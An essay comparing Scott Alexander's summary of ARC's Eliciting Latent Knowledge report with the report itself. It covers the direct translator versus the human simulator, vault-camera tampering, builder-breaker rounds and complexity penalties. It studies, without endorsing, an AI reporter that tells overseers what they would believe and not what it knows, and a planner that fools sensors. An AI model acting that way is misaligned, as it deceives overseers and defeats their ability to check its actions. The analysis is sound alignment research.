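Alexander's other example is a chess program that learns by playing against itself. In his description, one head of the network gets a reward when Black wins and the other when White wins, and these opposed goals make the network good at chess. This comes right after "ARC notes", but ARC's report doesn't mention chess, so the example appears to be his own.

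It doesn't describe the best-known programs of this kind. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaZero's network. A torso of 20 layers leads to a policy head, which gives a probability for every possible move, and a value head, which forecasts the result of the game. When Black is to move, the program turns the board around, so the same two heads play both colours. A separate value head for each colour would be redundant, because a forecast of 0.6 for White, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, means −0.6 for Black.

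*Learning to Play* (2026) describes the same pair of heads in AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program for the board game Go. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) treats the pair as standard, and Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* lists both heads for the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The Go program KataGo is probably the closest to Alexander's picture. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), its policy head has an extra output that predicts the opponent's next move, but this output isn't meant to make the opponent win.

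The mistake matters a little, because a reader could conclude that a truth-telling head works by opposing the main one, whereas the heads in ARC's design don't compete. AlphaZero's actual design would have been a better illustration, since one head proposes moves and the other evaluates the position.

McGrath and colleagues also built something much closer to a reporter. They fitted a simple formula to predict a human chess concept, such as whether the side to move has both its bishops or how freely its pieces can move, from the 16,384 values at the end of a layer. AlphaZero had never learned from a human game, yet the formulas predicted many of these concepts more accurately from its internal values than from the board position given to the network. The predictions were usually imperfect. The researchers could use an ordinary program to calculate the right label for any chess position, but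 nobody has such a program for ELK's vault, whose camera may be showing a photo.

### Where is the diamond?

To work out exactly what each reporter would answer, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor uses a Bayes net. Each variable in the net is a node, and arrows show which nodes depend on which. For every node, the net specifies how probable each value is, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Once some of the values are known, the rules of probability give updated probabilities for all the others, a process called inference.

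The predictor takes the earlier footage and the planned actions as given, infers everything else, and outputs its probabilities for the later footage. A person uses a different net to infer what happened from the actions and both the earlier and later footage.

In one of ARC's examples, the predictor has a node for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is at that position. The person has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "Inside the SmartVault", "Inside a robber's pack" and "Out of the country". The table shows a version with only four positions and invented probabilities. The first two positions are both on the pedestal and look the same on camera. In the tampered run, the camera shows a diamond only because a photo is in front of the lens. The person can't follow the actions in either run.

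| | Honest run | Tampered run |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor: diamond at (2, 2, 1), on the pedestal | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Predictor: diamond at (2, 3, 1), on the pedestal | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Predictor: diamond at (9, 2, 1), in a robber's pack | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Predictor: diamond at (900, 40, 0), abroad | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Forecast footage | Diamond on the pedestal | Diamond on the pedestal |
| Direct translator: diamond in the vault | 0.97 | 0.03 |
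| Human simulator: diamond in the vault | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The direct translator goes through the positions, assigns each one to a value of the person's node, and adds up the probabilities. The total for the vault is 0.60 + 0.37 = 0.97 in the honest run and 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03 in the tampered run. In the tampered run, it answers that the diamond is in a robber's pack.

The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage. Suppose that before seeing the later footage, the person thinks the diamond is as likely to be in the vault as not, and expects the camera to show a diamond 98% of the time if it is there and 1% of the time if it isn't. After seeing a diamond on camera, the person should put the probability that it is in the vault at (0.5 × 0.98) ÷ (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.01), or about 0.99. The footage is the same in both runs and the actions are equally baffling to the person, so the simulator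 gives the same answer in both.

According to Christiano and colleagues, the direct translator fills in the person's net with what the person *should* believe, while the human simulator fills it in with what the person *would* believe. Easy cases can't distinguish the two reporters. For example, if a thief openly carried off the diamond on camera, both would say that it was gone.

Alexander admits that he doesn't know much about Bayes nets and describes them as "little circles connected by lines". He adds that what the AI knows corresponds to "circle activations and weights", which sounds more like a neural network. His description leaves out probabilities, and so the idea of inference. When he then writes that the reporter can "do inference" in the human net, a reader relying on that description can't tell what the human simulator is supposed to be doing.

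Alexander explains why a human simulator is possible. He argues that a reporter has to know how people think in order to talk to them, so it could also work out what they would expect to hear. The argument is good, but it overstates what the direct translator needs to know. In the example, the translator has to know which positions people count as part of the vault, but not the 98% and the 1%. The simulator needs those two numbers instead of the positions. Some of ARC's proposed penalties depend on this difference.

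Christiano and colleagues agree that a good predictor will probably contain a model of human behaviour that the reporter could use. They don't rely on this in their argument, because a reporter that learned about people by itself would cause the same problem.

### Inference or flattery

Alexander's formal definition of the human simulator is close to ARC's. The simulator ignores what the security AI is "thinking", works out what a person would think in that situation, and tells the programmers that. Elsewhere, he describes the bad reporter as one that says what people "want to hear" or "expected to hear", and in one example it will "lie to us".

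A small change to the vault example shows how these descriptions differ. Suppose the owner badly wants the diamond to be safe and is 90% sure it will be. The building catches the thief, but the picture flickers. The owner thinks a flicker would occur in 1% of runs where the diamond is safe and in 60% of runs where someone has stolen it. After seeing the flicker, the owner should put the chance that the diamond is safe at (0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6), or about 13%.

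A human simulator would therefore report that the diamond is probably gone. This is false, the owner doesn't want to hear it, and it's the opposite of what the owner expected before seeing the footage. A flatterer would say that the diamond was safe, which happens to be true.

The human simulator repeats people's mistakes, whether reassuring or alarming. In ARC's examples the mistakes are nearly always reassuring, because the search for good-looking footage tends to find cases where people are wrongly pleased. The simulator's errors would therefore often look like flattery, as Alexander suggests, but they would come from the choice of plans, even if the reporter had no wish to please.

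Christiano and colleagues show this more concretely in an appendix, where they write out both reporters as short programs. The setting is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. Its imaginary inhabitants see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They infer objects, such as a five-cell object that moves diagonally, from patterns in these counts. The predictor assigns a probability to each possible history of the whole grid.

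If someone asks whether an object is at a certain place, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of the histories in which the matching pattern of cells is there. The human simulator turns each history into block counts, works out what an inhabitant would infer from them, and averages the results, weighted by the predictor's probabilities. It does not find the true answer and then withhold it.

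The program also shows that the simulator uses everything the predictor has computed about the footage but nothing it has computed about the room. Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 0.8 to footage of a diamond and 0.2 to footage of an empty pedestal. Suppose also that a person would put the chance that the diamond is in the vault at 0.99 after seeing the diamond footage and 0.02 after seeing the empty pedestal. The simulator's answer is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.80.

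The idea of a scheming reporter came before Alexander. Christiano and colleagues consider reporters that plan how to score well in training, and they describe failures as wrong answers given "despite knowing better". But "knowing better" applies to the model as a whole, and the human simulator doesn't use the part that holds the knowledge. This distinction affects which remedies a reader would try. If the reporter wanted to please people, penalising every flattering answer they caught might help. Those penalties wouldn't affect a human simulator, because its false answers are exactly the ones people believe.

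*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem without flattery. It renames the human simulator the "evaluation simulator", because something other than a person may check the answers in training. In one example, an engineer labels code as correct or faulty. An evaluation simulator would call subtly faulty code correct because the engineer would miss the fault. The paper's main theorem formalizes the tie from the mirror example. If a training method doesn't favor any one of several equally capable systems, it may produce the simulator even if every label is right.

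They also distinguish honesty from truthfulness. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable. In symbols, y is an honest answer about Y if no other value has a higher probability than P(Y = y | what the AI observes), where P is the AI's own probability. In the tampered run, the honest answer is "in a robber's pack", which the AI gives a probability of 0.95. If the diamond had fallen out of the pack and was still in the vault, that answer would be honest but not truthful.

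A direct translator reports what the AI believes, so it is honest but not necessarily correct. Alexander uses the phrase "truthful AI" in his title and writes about training the new head to tell the truth. In the vault example, he describes the head as reporting truthfully "on the AI's innards", which is closer to what ELK requires.

### Straightforward questions

ELK covers only plain questions with clear answers, and Christiano and colleagues call this version of the problem "narrow". The AI doesn't have to teach people new concepts, and it may attribute anything they can't understand to chance.

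ARC also uses a strawberry example to show the limits of what ELK has to answer. Suppose an AI has to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch. It is unclear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so ELK doesn't need to settle whether the result is a real one. But if someone asks whether it came from a strawberry plant in the usual way, the reporter has to answer correctly.

Alexander never mentions the limit. His question "where's the diamond?" falls well within it. "Will this action lead to murder?" is less clear-cut because murder depends on intention and law, and asking whether anyone will die would be simpler. In the mirror section, his imaginary user asks for a superintelligent insight, which is outside the limit. He doesn't present this as an ELK question, but he says the same line of thinking leads to ELK, so a reader could easily conclude that the aim is to make a superintelligence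 explain everything it knows.

ARC is asking for much less than that. This makes the problem look more manageable and the failure more surprising, since a human simulator can get even the simplest question wrong. Christiano and colleagues think narrow answers may be enough for safety. If people can make sure they stay alive, healthy and free to learn, they can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves.

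### One test case among several

"The ARC team really like modeling this as Bayes nets," Alexander writes, and he adds that people have a Bayes net too. ARC's argument doesn't depend on this being literally true, though it sounds like a theory of how minds work. A reader could fairly object that neither brains nor neural networks are Bayes nets, and the argument would be unaffected.

Christiano and colleagues expect a real model to be much messier, with rules of thumb, some deduction, and different methods for different situations. They use the Bayes net because they want a training method that works however the AI reasons. Such a method has to work for an AI that reasons with a Bayes net, so they can rule out any method that fails there. If a method passes, they would still test it on messier systems before accepting it.

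In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC told entrants that the Bayes net was "just one test case" and mentioned another, in which the AI makes deductions from premises that a neural network generates.

Christiano and colleagues doubt that the messiness of realistic AIs would make honest reporters easier to train, though it might delay the point at which a training method fails. In their caricatured example, a method that works for Bayes nets with up to a billion parameters might keep working for a realistic AI with up to a trillion, because most of the AI's parameters wouldn't belong to a single model of the world.

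### Ontology mismatch

In this field, an ontology is the set of concepts that a person or an AI uses to model the world. In the vault example, one ontology has positions and the other has places like "a robber's pack", but converting between them takes only a little addition.

Christiano and colleagues worry about much larger mismatches. An AI might represent atoms where people think of solid objects. It might forecast the distant future from principles about how ideas spread, without representing individual people. They worry most about mismatches too messy to describe as a difference in level of abstraction, in which the AI's internal values reflect reality well but have no short explanation. To find out whether a diamond is in the room, a translator might have to check whether the 38th node equals the 187th, although neither node means anything to a person.

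People may also lack some of the AI's knowledge. For example, a plan could corrupt the camera's software through a quirk of transistors that no human has noticed. *Prizes for ELK proposals* assumes that such gaps remain even after people get help from AI assistants. People could fill them eventually, but not with the computing power available. Whether the diamond is still there remains a simple question, even if its disappearance is hard to explain.

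Alexander says the reporter's job is to translate "from the AI's ontology to ours and back again". He doesn't define "ontology", but he warns that the AI's concepts may be incomprehensible, and he later uses the example of atoms to explain why translation could be complicated. He leaves out ARC's uncertainty about what a correct translation would be.

Christiano and colleagues can't say precisely what the translating functions should do, or why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that both nets make good predictions because both correspond to the same reality, so a translation could go from the AI's net to reality and from there to the person's net. This is only a sketch, but they don't need a general answer to start work. They just need cases like the Game of Life, where the right translation is obvious. They say they don't know whether finding the right correspondence is 50%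 or only 5% of the remaining difficulty.

Friedl and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the AI and the people questioning it share the same variables. They acknowledge this limitation and ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about something with no counterpart in the AI's model.

Christiano and colleagues discuss a borderline case close to this. An AI knows that viruses cause flu, while the people questioning it blame miasma, or bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only way these people can explain such an outbreak. The AI should say there was miasma, because something real causes the pattern the word refers to. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, the AI should say there was no miasma, although people who saw the same ten patients might well blame it again. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't reject a training method for getting this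 wrong, since the human idea of miasma is too vague to give a clear right answer.

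## The builder and breaker method

ARC would not count a wrong answer about miasma against a training method, because its rules for what counts as a failure exclude vague questions. The rules are part of a game that Christiano and colleagues use to organise their research. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker describes a situation in which the method would fail. One person can play both roles. Christiano described much the same procedure in an earlier post, *My research methodology*, as alternating between thinking of an algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails.

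### The five steps of a round

Christiano and colleagues list five steps. The examples in brackets come from the simplest proposal, in which the reporter learns from cases that people can follow.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy. (Train the reporter on questions that people can answer confidently.)
2. The breaker proposes a test case in which the strategy might fail. (The predictor and the people use different Bayes nets.)
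3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that case. (The direct translator.)
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. (The human simulator.)
5. The builder can try to argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible.

In the last step, the builder may ask for more details and look for a contradiction, or argue that training would find the right reporter. If the builder succeeds, the breaker returns to step 2 to find a new case; otherwise, the builder returns to step 1 to find a new strategy. Often the builder can first revise the reporter described in step 3, for instance by borrowing an idea from the breaker's bad reporter.

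To rule out a scenario, the builder has to show that it contradicts itself or something that people know about the world. Saying that it is unlikely isn't enough. *My research methodology* gives an example. Christiano imagines an AI that predicts everything by simulating physics at a very low level. It reads its camera data directly from the simulated computer, so it never learns how atoms relate to the things people care about. He then notices that this is impossible, because the computer running the simulation would have to be part of the simulation.

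The breaker's earlier story was impossible, but the breaker can replace it with one that is harder to dismiss. An AI could reason roughly about some things and still use a model that is lower-level than ours, or simply alien, so the builder faces the same difficulty again.

Most rounds are informal. The breaker begins by trying to defeat a whole category of strategies. If that proves hard, the builder fills in details, which gives the breaker more to attack. Both players may leave things vague as long as they could make them precise if asked, much as mathematicians leave routine steps out of a proof. Christiano and colleagues say they rely on the game roughly as theoretical fields rely on proof and empirical fields rely on experiment. They hope to end up with either a strategy that nobody can break on paper, which would then be ready for experiments, or a test case that defeats every strategy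 they can think of and makes them doubt that ELK is possible.

### What the breaker has to show

To win, the breaker must show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows this.

Christiano and colleagues accept that a model understands a question if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the terms mean. A model that can predict what people would say about "diamond" and "still in the room" should therefore understand the question "Is the diamond still in the room?"

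An answer is unambiguously wrong if the question is about something concrete and the situation is a clear example of it. A robber who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real one has clearly stolen it. But if someone replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years, it's hard to say whether this is a robbery, so the breaker can't win by describing a reporter that fails to mention one.

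The breaker can reuse the argument about the photo to show that the model knows. If a model predicts footage of a diamond because the building will put a convincing fake on the pedestal, the model very probably knows that the real diamond is gone.

### A round with a human operator

The first strategy Alexander explains is meant to produce better labels. In the simplest proposal, the labels come from people who watch the footage. The builder instead suggests that one person, the operator, run the vault by hand and try to fool another, the observer. The operator knows what she did, so she supplies the answers for training.

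Christiano and colleagues imagine that the camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds her plan around 9. The observer thinks of 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that copies the observer answers that the camera is fine. This contradicts the operator's label, so the reporter's loss goes up, while the direct translator gives the right answer.

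If each observer checked three of the 100 vulnerabilities at random, they would check the right one only 3% of the time. A reporter that copied them would be wrong in about 970 of 1,000 runs with this kind of tampering.

The breaker replies with a better simulator. The operator and the observer have the same concepts, and if she explained her plan, he could follow it. A reporter could therefore use those human concepts to check all 100 vulnerabilities instead of three. It would find number 9 and match all 1,000 labels.

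A reporter couldn't do this perfectly in every case. If the operator encrypted a message, for example, decrypting it could take impossibly long. So the breaker proposes a reporter that makes the best inferences it can with human concepts. This reporter will sometimes be wrong, but only when the predictor has also missed the operator's trick, and then the direct translator will be wrong too. If the predictor correctly predicted that the footage would look normal, it must have found the vulnerability, and a reporter that searches as thoroughly should also find it. Christiano and colleagues say this argument has some important subtleties, which they return to when discussing limits on the reporter's computing time.

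| What happens | Reporter that copies the observer | Reporter with the best inference in human concepts | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief tampers openly | Right | Right | Right |
| The operator uses vulnerability 9 | Usually wrong | Right | Right |
| The operator's trick fools the predictor too | Usually wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| The AI uses a physical effect that no human knows about | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

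Only the cases in the bottom row distinguish the direct translator from the improved simulator. The operator can't deliberately add such cases to the training data, because they involve effects she has never heard of. If she triggered one by accident, she would be as surprised as the observer.

Alexander includes both the proposal and ARC's reply to it. In his version, a human operator tapes a photo of the diamond over the camera lens so skilfully that nobody could tell, then marks the run "BAD RESULT". Training on this example penalises a reporter that says what a human observer would believe and rewards one that translates what the AI knows. Alexander then briefly and correctly explains ARC's objection that the reporter can work out which tricks a human operator is likely to try, while a superintelligent AI might find tricks that she never would.

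Alexander describes the operator as "a smarter human", but in ARC's version her only advantage is that she made the plan. The breaker's reply depends on this, because if the operator were smart enough to have concepts that the observer lacked, a reporter limited to the observer's concepts would get some of her labels wrong.

Alexander also uses "human simulator" for both the reporter that copies the observer and the one that matches all the operator's labels. A reader could easily wonder how the simulator that training has just penalised can then score as well as the translator. Christiano and colleagues also use the name for both, but only after explaining the difference.

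### Improving the people instead of the labels

Because the AI might exploit facts that people don't know, the builder next proposes teaching people those facts. AI assistants could help them propose hypotheses, run experiments and do science much faster. The operator could then use the unfamiliar physical effect deliberately and label the result correctly, while a reporter limited to the old human concepts would get it wrong.

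The assistants might be untrustworthy too. Researchers have suggested several ways to address this, including debate and iterated amplification, which roughly involve breaking a task into pieces small enough for people to check. Christiano and colleagues think these methods may have serious problems, but they assume for the sake of argument that these problems can all be solved, to see whether any difficulty would remain.

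The breaker answers that gradient descent may be a more efficient way to learn about the world than science. ARC wants a solution to ELK to be competitive, meaning that it adds only a little to the compute needed to train the AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training the predictor takes 100 units of compute and the developers can spare another 10 to make it honest, but teaching people everything the predictor knows would take 1,000. People would learn only some of it, and the AI could still use the rest to tamper with the camera. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. They find it very plausible that the second model would take significantly more compute to train.

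The builder could defeat this counterexample by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. Christiano and colleagues consider this a legitimate move, but they don't see how to make the argument.

The builder proposes to give people the results of gradient descent directly. In a speculative method called imitative generalization, a computer searches through possible changes to people's picture of the world and picks the one that would most help them predict the data. It penalizes changes that people consider improbable. The operator then adopts the new picture, runs the vault and answers the training questions.

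This time the breaker answers with ontology mismatch. The builder hopes that the new picture will add facts about transistors and keep the concepts "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the picture that predicts best may not include diamonds or robbers at all. It may also keep the words but change what they refer to, which is worse if nobody notices. People who adopted it might predict the footage extremely well without knowing whether the diamond was in the room.

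Christiano and colleagues don't think this settles the matter. They compare the situation to receiving the code for our universe from aliens who are simulating it, along with a program that turns the simulation into video. Discovering the code by ordinary science might take tens of thousands of years. With the code and the video side by side, people might find the part that corresponds to a diamond within a few years, and it might then be obvious that they had found it. But Christiano and colleagues can't yet say how people would recognise the right correspondence in general, and a naive search for it could turn up a human simulator again. They conclude that better labels alone won't be enough, and turn to penalties that depend on how the reporter works.

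After discussing the operator, Alexander skips from page 25 of the report to page 38, where the penalties begin. This is probably the most serious omission in his account of the method. A reader who has just learned that the operator doesn't know enough will naturally suggest a better-informed operator, perhaps with an AI to help her, and the skipped pages contain ARC's answer to that suggestion. Without them, the objection seems to concern only the limits of one clever person. ARC's conclusion is much broader, since it covers any labels that people could produce at a reasonable cost, even with excellent AI help.

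### What the post keeps of the game

The method's name appears once in Alexander's post, as "the builder-breaker research game", in a long quotation near the end. He doesn't explain the method, but his post keeps its back-and-forth. After making the case for the operator, he writes "It all works out!", then tells readers that the ARC team doesn't think so. He treats the other two proposals the same way.

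Readers don't learn from the post that the method has two roles, what the breaker has to show, or that the builder may answer back. In the post's account, a proposal fails as soon as ARC raises an objection, so readers could easily get the impression that ARC would find something wrong with any proposal.

Alexander warns that many of the objections "will seem speculative or nitpicky or bizarre" and adds that the ARC team admits this. Christiano and colleagues do say they are open to "weird" counterexamples that seem plausible but unlikely, but they don't concede that the objections are nitpicks. The rules are good evidence that they aren't, because a failure counts only if the model gives a plainly wrong answer to an easy question when it knows the right one. Alexander doesn't mention that the slow replacement of a diamond's atoms wouldn't count, which would have shown readers that ARC rejects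 real nitpicks.

The builder's right to reply would also have made the objections look less speculative, because it forces the breaker to supply details and drop stories that turn out to be impossible. The objections would still have looked just as bizarre, since the rules let the breaker win with a very improbable case. A reader who knows this still needs a reason to care about such cases.

### Arguments over the worst case

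Alexander's reason is that ARC wants to prepare for real superintelligences, which will have options that people can't comprehend, and that "the slightest failure means doom". Christiano and colleagues put more weight on timing. They fear that a method that works for human-level AI, such as one that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people, could stop working soon afterwards and leave too little time to develop another. There might be no clear warning until the danger was close, and rapid progress would make these problems worse.

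ARC also thinks the worst case may be easier to study, which Alexander doesn't mention. It is often simpler to think of one way a method could fail than to predict how a trained network will behave in practice. Researchers can use small artificial examples like the Bayes net, and can try many strategies on paper in the time it would take to build and test one. ARC's examples are strange partly because such examples are convenient to work with.

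Alexander is right that ARC doesn't expect a mathematical proof. In *My research methodology*, Christiano hopes at best for convincing arguments and some years of unsuccessful searching for a plausible failure. But Alexander also says that ARC wants to "maximize the number of pessimistic assumptions" needed for a method to fail. By that standard, a method that fails only under five unlikely assumptions would be better than one that fails under two, but both lose under the rules of the game.

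The method depends heavily on how generously one reads "plausible". A commenter on Christiano's post distinguished between being unable to think of any plausible failure and being unable to think of any that is logically and physically possible. Christiano replied that he didn't see these as very different. In another reply, he said he treats a story as "plausible until proven implausible", which puts the burden of proof on the builder.

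In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher whom Christiano and colleagues thank in the report, compares this kind of assumption to one in cryptography. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though they know that usually nobody does. If they find a method that keeps messages private under this assumption, it will also work in easier conditions, whereas a method designed for easier conditions might fail when someone is eavesdropping. If they find none, they learn that they must keep eavesdroppers out in some other way.

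One entrant in ARC's contest, who later reviewed the report, didn't accept this standard. The entrant got the most value from seeing the builder and breaker at work and called this style of thinking straightforward and elegant, but found it strange to reject a proposal over a single counterexample and didn't find ARC's reasons compelling. Ranking proposals by how much they would reduce the risk seemed more natural, for instance by saying that one raised the chance of getting the direct translator by about 2%. The entrant also wanted to know what ARC would do if human-level AI were two years away and the worst case remained unsolved. The entrant knew the rules well, so Alexander's omission of them can explain only part of why the objections look bizarre.

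Shlegeris makes a distinction that partly supports the entrant. Unlike the breaker, gradient descent doesn't search for ways to defeat a strategy, so if a few bad models could get through training, their frequency is what matters. Suppose one strategy would produce a human simulator 1% of the time and another 60% of the time. The breaker can defeat both, but a developer who had to use one of them tomorrow should clearly use the first.

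A small chance of getting a bad reporter is reassuring, but the argument doesn't extend to a small rate of bad answers, because the vault's search looks for plans that seem good. If a reporter is wrong about one plan in a million and the search covers a billion plans, the reporter will be wrong about roughly 1,000 of them, and the search will choose one of those if it looks best.

The entrant's ranking would also require probabilities that nobody had. Estimating them means knowing what large networks tend to learn and how this changes as they grow, and Christiano chose the worst case largely to avoid depending on such facts. The criticism is therefore stronger as advice about which method to use in practice than as advice about what to research. ARC partly agreed about practice, since Christiano and colleagues expected a "best guess" approach to draw on many of the ideas they had rejected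 in the worst case.

Christiano's arguments are now closer to the entrant's. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), which announced his return as executive director, he guesses that existing methods have a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He presents ARC's work as a backup plan for that case and gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. The work has also become more probabilistic. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably small.

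## The proposed fixes the post explains

One strategy has a human operator label the runs, which changes the answers a reporter learns from. The other two strategies Alexander explains leave those answers unchanged and add a penalty, in the hope that training will produce the direct translator rather than the human simulator, even when both answer every question equally well.

### How a penalty settles a tie

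Ordinary training looks for the reporter with the lowest loss on the questions. With a penalty, it looks for the lowest value of a sum:

total = question-answering loss + λ × penalty

The penalty measures a property of the reporter other than its accuracy, such as its size or how long it takes to answer, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Christiano and colleagues set λ to 0.1 in their sample code. Suppose the translator and the simulator both have a loss of 0.010 on the questions, and the penalty is 2 for the translator and 3 for the simulator. The totals are then 0.210 and 0.310, so training favors the translator. Because their losses are equal, the translator would still have the lower total if λ were much smaller.

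If some labels are wrong, the penalty also has to make up for the loss they add to the truthful rule. In the earlier example, 20 wrong labels out of 10,000 added about 0.009. With λ at 0.1, training would still select the truthful rule if its penalty were more than about 0.09 lower than the competing rule's. A higher λ would allow for more errors, but if λ were too high, training would select a tiny reporter that answered badly.

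On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander introduces penalties with the example of an AI whose trainers punish it for killing humans. It might learn not to kill humans, to spare only people without purple hair, or to spare everyone except on 18 May 2025. A penalty on complexity favours the first rule because the other two are the same rule with an exception added. This explains clearly why penalties help, but it makes the task look easier than it is. A rule with an exception is always longer than the rule alone, but the human simulator and the translator are separate procedures, and either could be shorter. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic penalties to deal with arbitrary exceptions.

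### Why a complexity penalty can backfire

There are several ways to penalise complexity. Weight decay pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training, and early stopping ends training before the network has time to fit an elaborate rule. The sample code adds up the squares of the reporter's parameters, so parameters of 0.5, −1 and 2 would give a penalty of 0.25 + 1 + 4 = 5.25. Christiano and colleagues don't choose one measure, since they think the same counterexample defeats essentially all of them. The argument is easiest to follow if complexity means the number of bits needed to write the reporter down.

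The human simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, including how its concepts relate, along with a method of inference and a way to extract the footage from the predictor. It seems obvious that the direct translator should be simpler, since it only has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms. As Alexander explains, the AI has already worked out where the diamond is, so the translator only has to convert a few terms, while the simulator has to reproduce human thought.

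The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The simulator's size depends on the human model, which stays the same, but the translator's size depends on how much that model differs from the predictor's. In ARC's example, the difference grows as the predictor moves from modeling rigid objects to modeling molecules, atoms and finally fields. The sizes below are invented.

| How the predictor models the room | Direct translator | Human simulator | Which one the penalty favours |
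|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid objects | 100,000 bits | 2 million bits | Translator |
| Molecules | 1 million bits | 2 million bits | Translator |
| Atoms | 10 million bits | 2 million bits | Simulator |
| Fields | 50 million bits | 2 million bits | Simulator |

Once the translator exceeds 2 million bits, the penalty works against it, and a larger λ strengthens that effect. Alexander describes this reversal correctly. He also says ARC doubts the penalty will *always* favour the translator, which is more accurate than saying the penalty doesn't work.

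He leaves out the builder's attempt to rescue the idea by training a separate reporter for each kind of question, or even for a single question. A simulator that only answers questions about diamonds still needs most of the human model, because a person might use almost any of it to infer where the diamond is. A translator for the same questions needs only a few definitions. If it were a hundredth the size of the full translator, it would take 500,000 bits in the last row of the table and again have a smaller penalty than the simulator. One trustworthy answer could be useful, because people could then train a general reporter that had to agree with it. But the breaker can enlarge the predictor again. If the full translator grew to 400 million bits, the narrow one would take 4 million and have a larger penalty than the simulator.

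ARC's example at this point asks how many people are in the room, but Alexander asks where the diamond is. He writes that for an AI that thinks in low-level physics, this question means looking up diamond atom 1, diamond atom 2 and so on. The change keeps the story in the vault, but a diamond is a poor choice for this argument. A one-carat diamond has about 10²² atoms, so looking them all up would take a very long time, but the instructions could be short because the atoms are nearly all carbon in the same repeating arrangement. The instructions for recognising a person from a list of atoms would be much longer. Alexander's example therefore fits a penalty on computing time, which he doesn't discuss, better than a penalty on complexity.

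Christiano and colleagues make the argument more precise with the Game of Life. The translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. If the five-cell object had five million cells instead, the translator might have to store all five million. The inhabitants only know how an object behaves, so their description would hardly change. The inhabitants' model also gets somewhat more complex as objects grow, but more slowly.

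Alexander quotes ARC's reservations about the physics example at length. ARC concedes that the example isn't realistic and that the translator couldn't keep growing forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. But the counterexample only needs the translator to outgrow the simulator, and Christiano and colleagues think it's already plausible that translating the inner workings of existing networks would be quite complex.

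### Reporters that fit too many predictors

The last of Alexander's three strategies exploits a different weakness of the simulator. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. The translator that compares the 38th node with the 187th would produce gibberish if attached to a predictor whose 38th node meant something else. The simulator would work equally well with any predictor that represented the footage and the actions in the same way, so people could penalise reporters that work with too many predictors.

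Alexander compares this to testing an interpreter you have hired to translate Chinese but suspect of making things up. You play a recording in Japanese, Arabic or Klingon without saying that it isn't Chinese. If the interpreter admits to not understanding it, the earlier translations were probably honest, but an interpreter who translates it as fluently as ever is a fraud.

The analogy differs from ARC's proposal in two ways. First, an honest interpreter notices that the recording isn't in Chinese, but a direct translator need not detect any change and would compare the 38th and 187th nodes as usual, giving a meaningless answer. Second, Alexander describes a test in which people alter the security AI and see whether the translator gets confused, whereas ARC proposes a term in the training score. Alexander credits Christiano with the example of switching the AI from atomic physics to quantum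 field theory. That example isn't in the text of ARC's report, though atoms and fields appear there as successive layers in the complexity argument, and Alexander may have taken it from an illustration.

Christiano and colleagues suggest taking the logarithm of the number of predictors that the reporter works well with and adding it to a penalty for complexity or computing time. Alexander quotes the formula without explaining why it has a logarithm. It has one because picking one item out of 2ᵏ possibilities takes k bits. If a reporter works with 2ᵏ predictors, someone who already has the reporter needs k more bits to identify the real predictor. The reporter's own size plus the logarithm is therefore roughly the number of bits needed to describe the reporter and the predictor together.

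This helps the translator because much of the information in it is also information about the predictor, just as a dictionary between two languages tells you a lot about both. Suppose the predictor takes 100 million bits to describe and the translator takes 50 million, 49 million of which are also information about the predictor. Describing the predictor then takes another 51 million bits, for a total of 101 million. The simulator takes only 2 million bits but contains almost no information about the predictor, so its total is about 102 million. The translator's total is slightly lower, even though the translator itself is 25 times the size of the simulator.

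To turn this into an algorithm, ARC has to define "works well" and find a way to count the predictors. Roughly, a reporter works well with a predictor if its answers look plausible to a person who sees the predictor's forecasts. Nobody could count all the predictors that meet this standard, so the algorithm instead starts from the real predictor and uses gradient descent to look for a simpler one that still works well with the reporter. The more it can simplify the predictor, the higher the penalty. A predictor that was certain nothing interesting would ever happen could work well with almost any reporter, so people would also have to check that the predictor's probabilities were sensible, for instance that it didn't treat every theft as practically impossible.

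### The reporter that memorises its predictor

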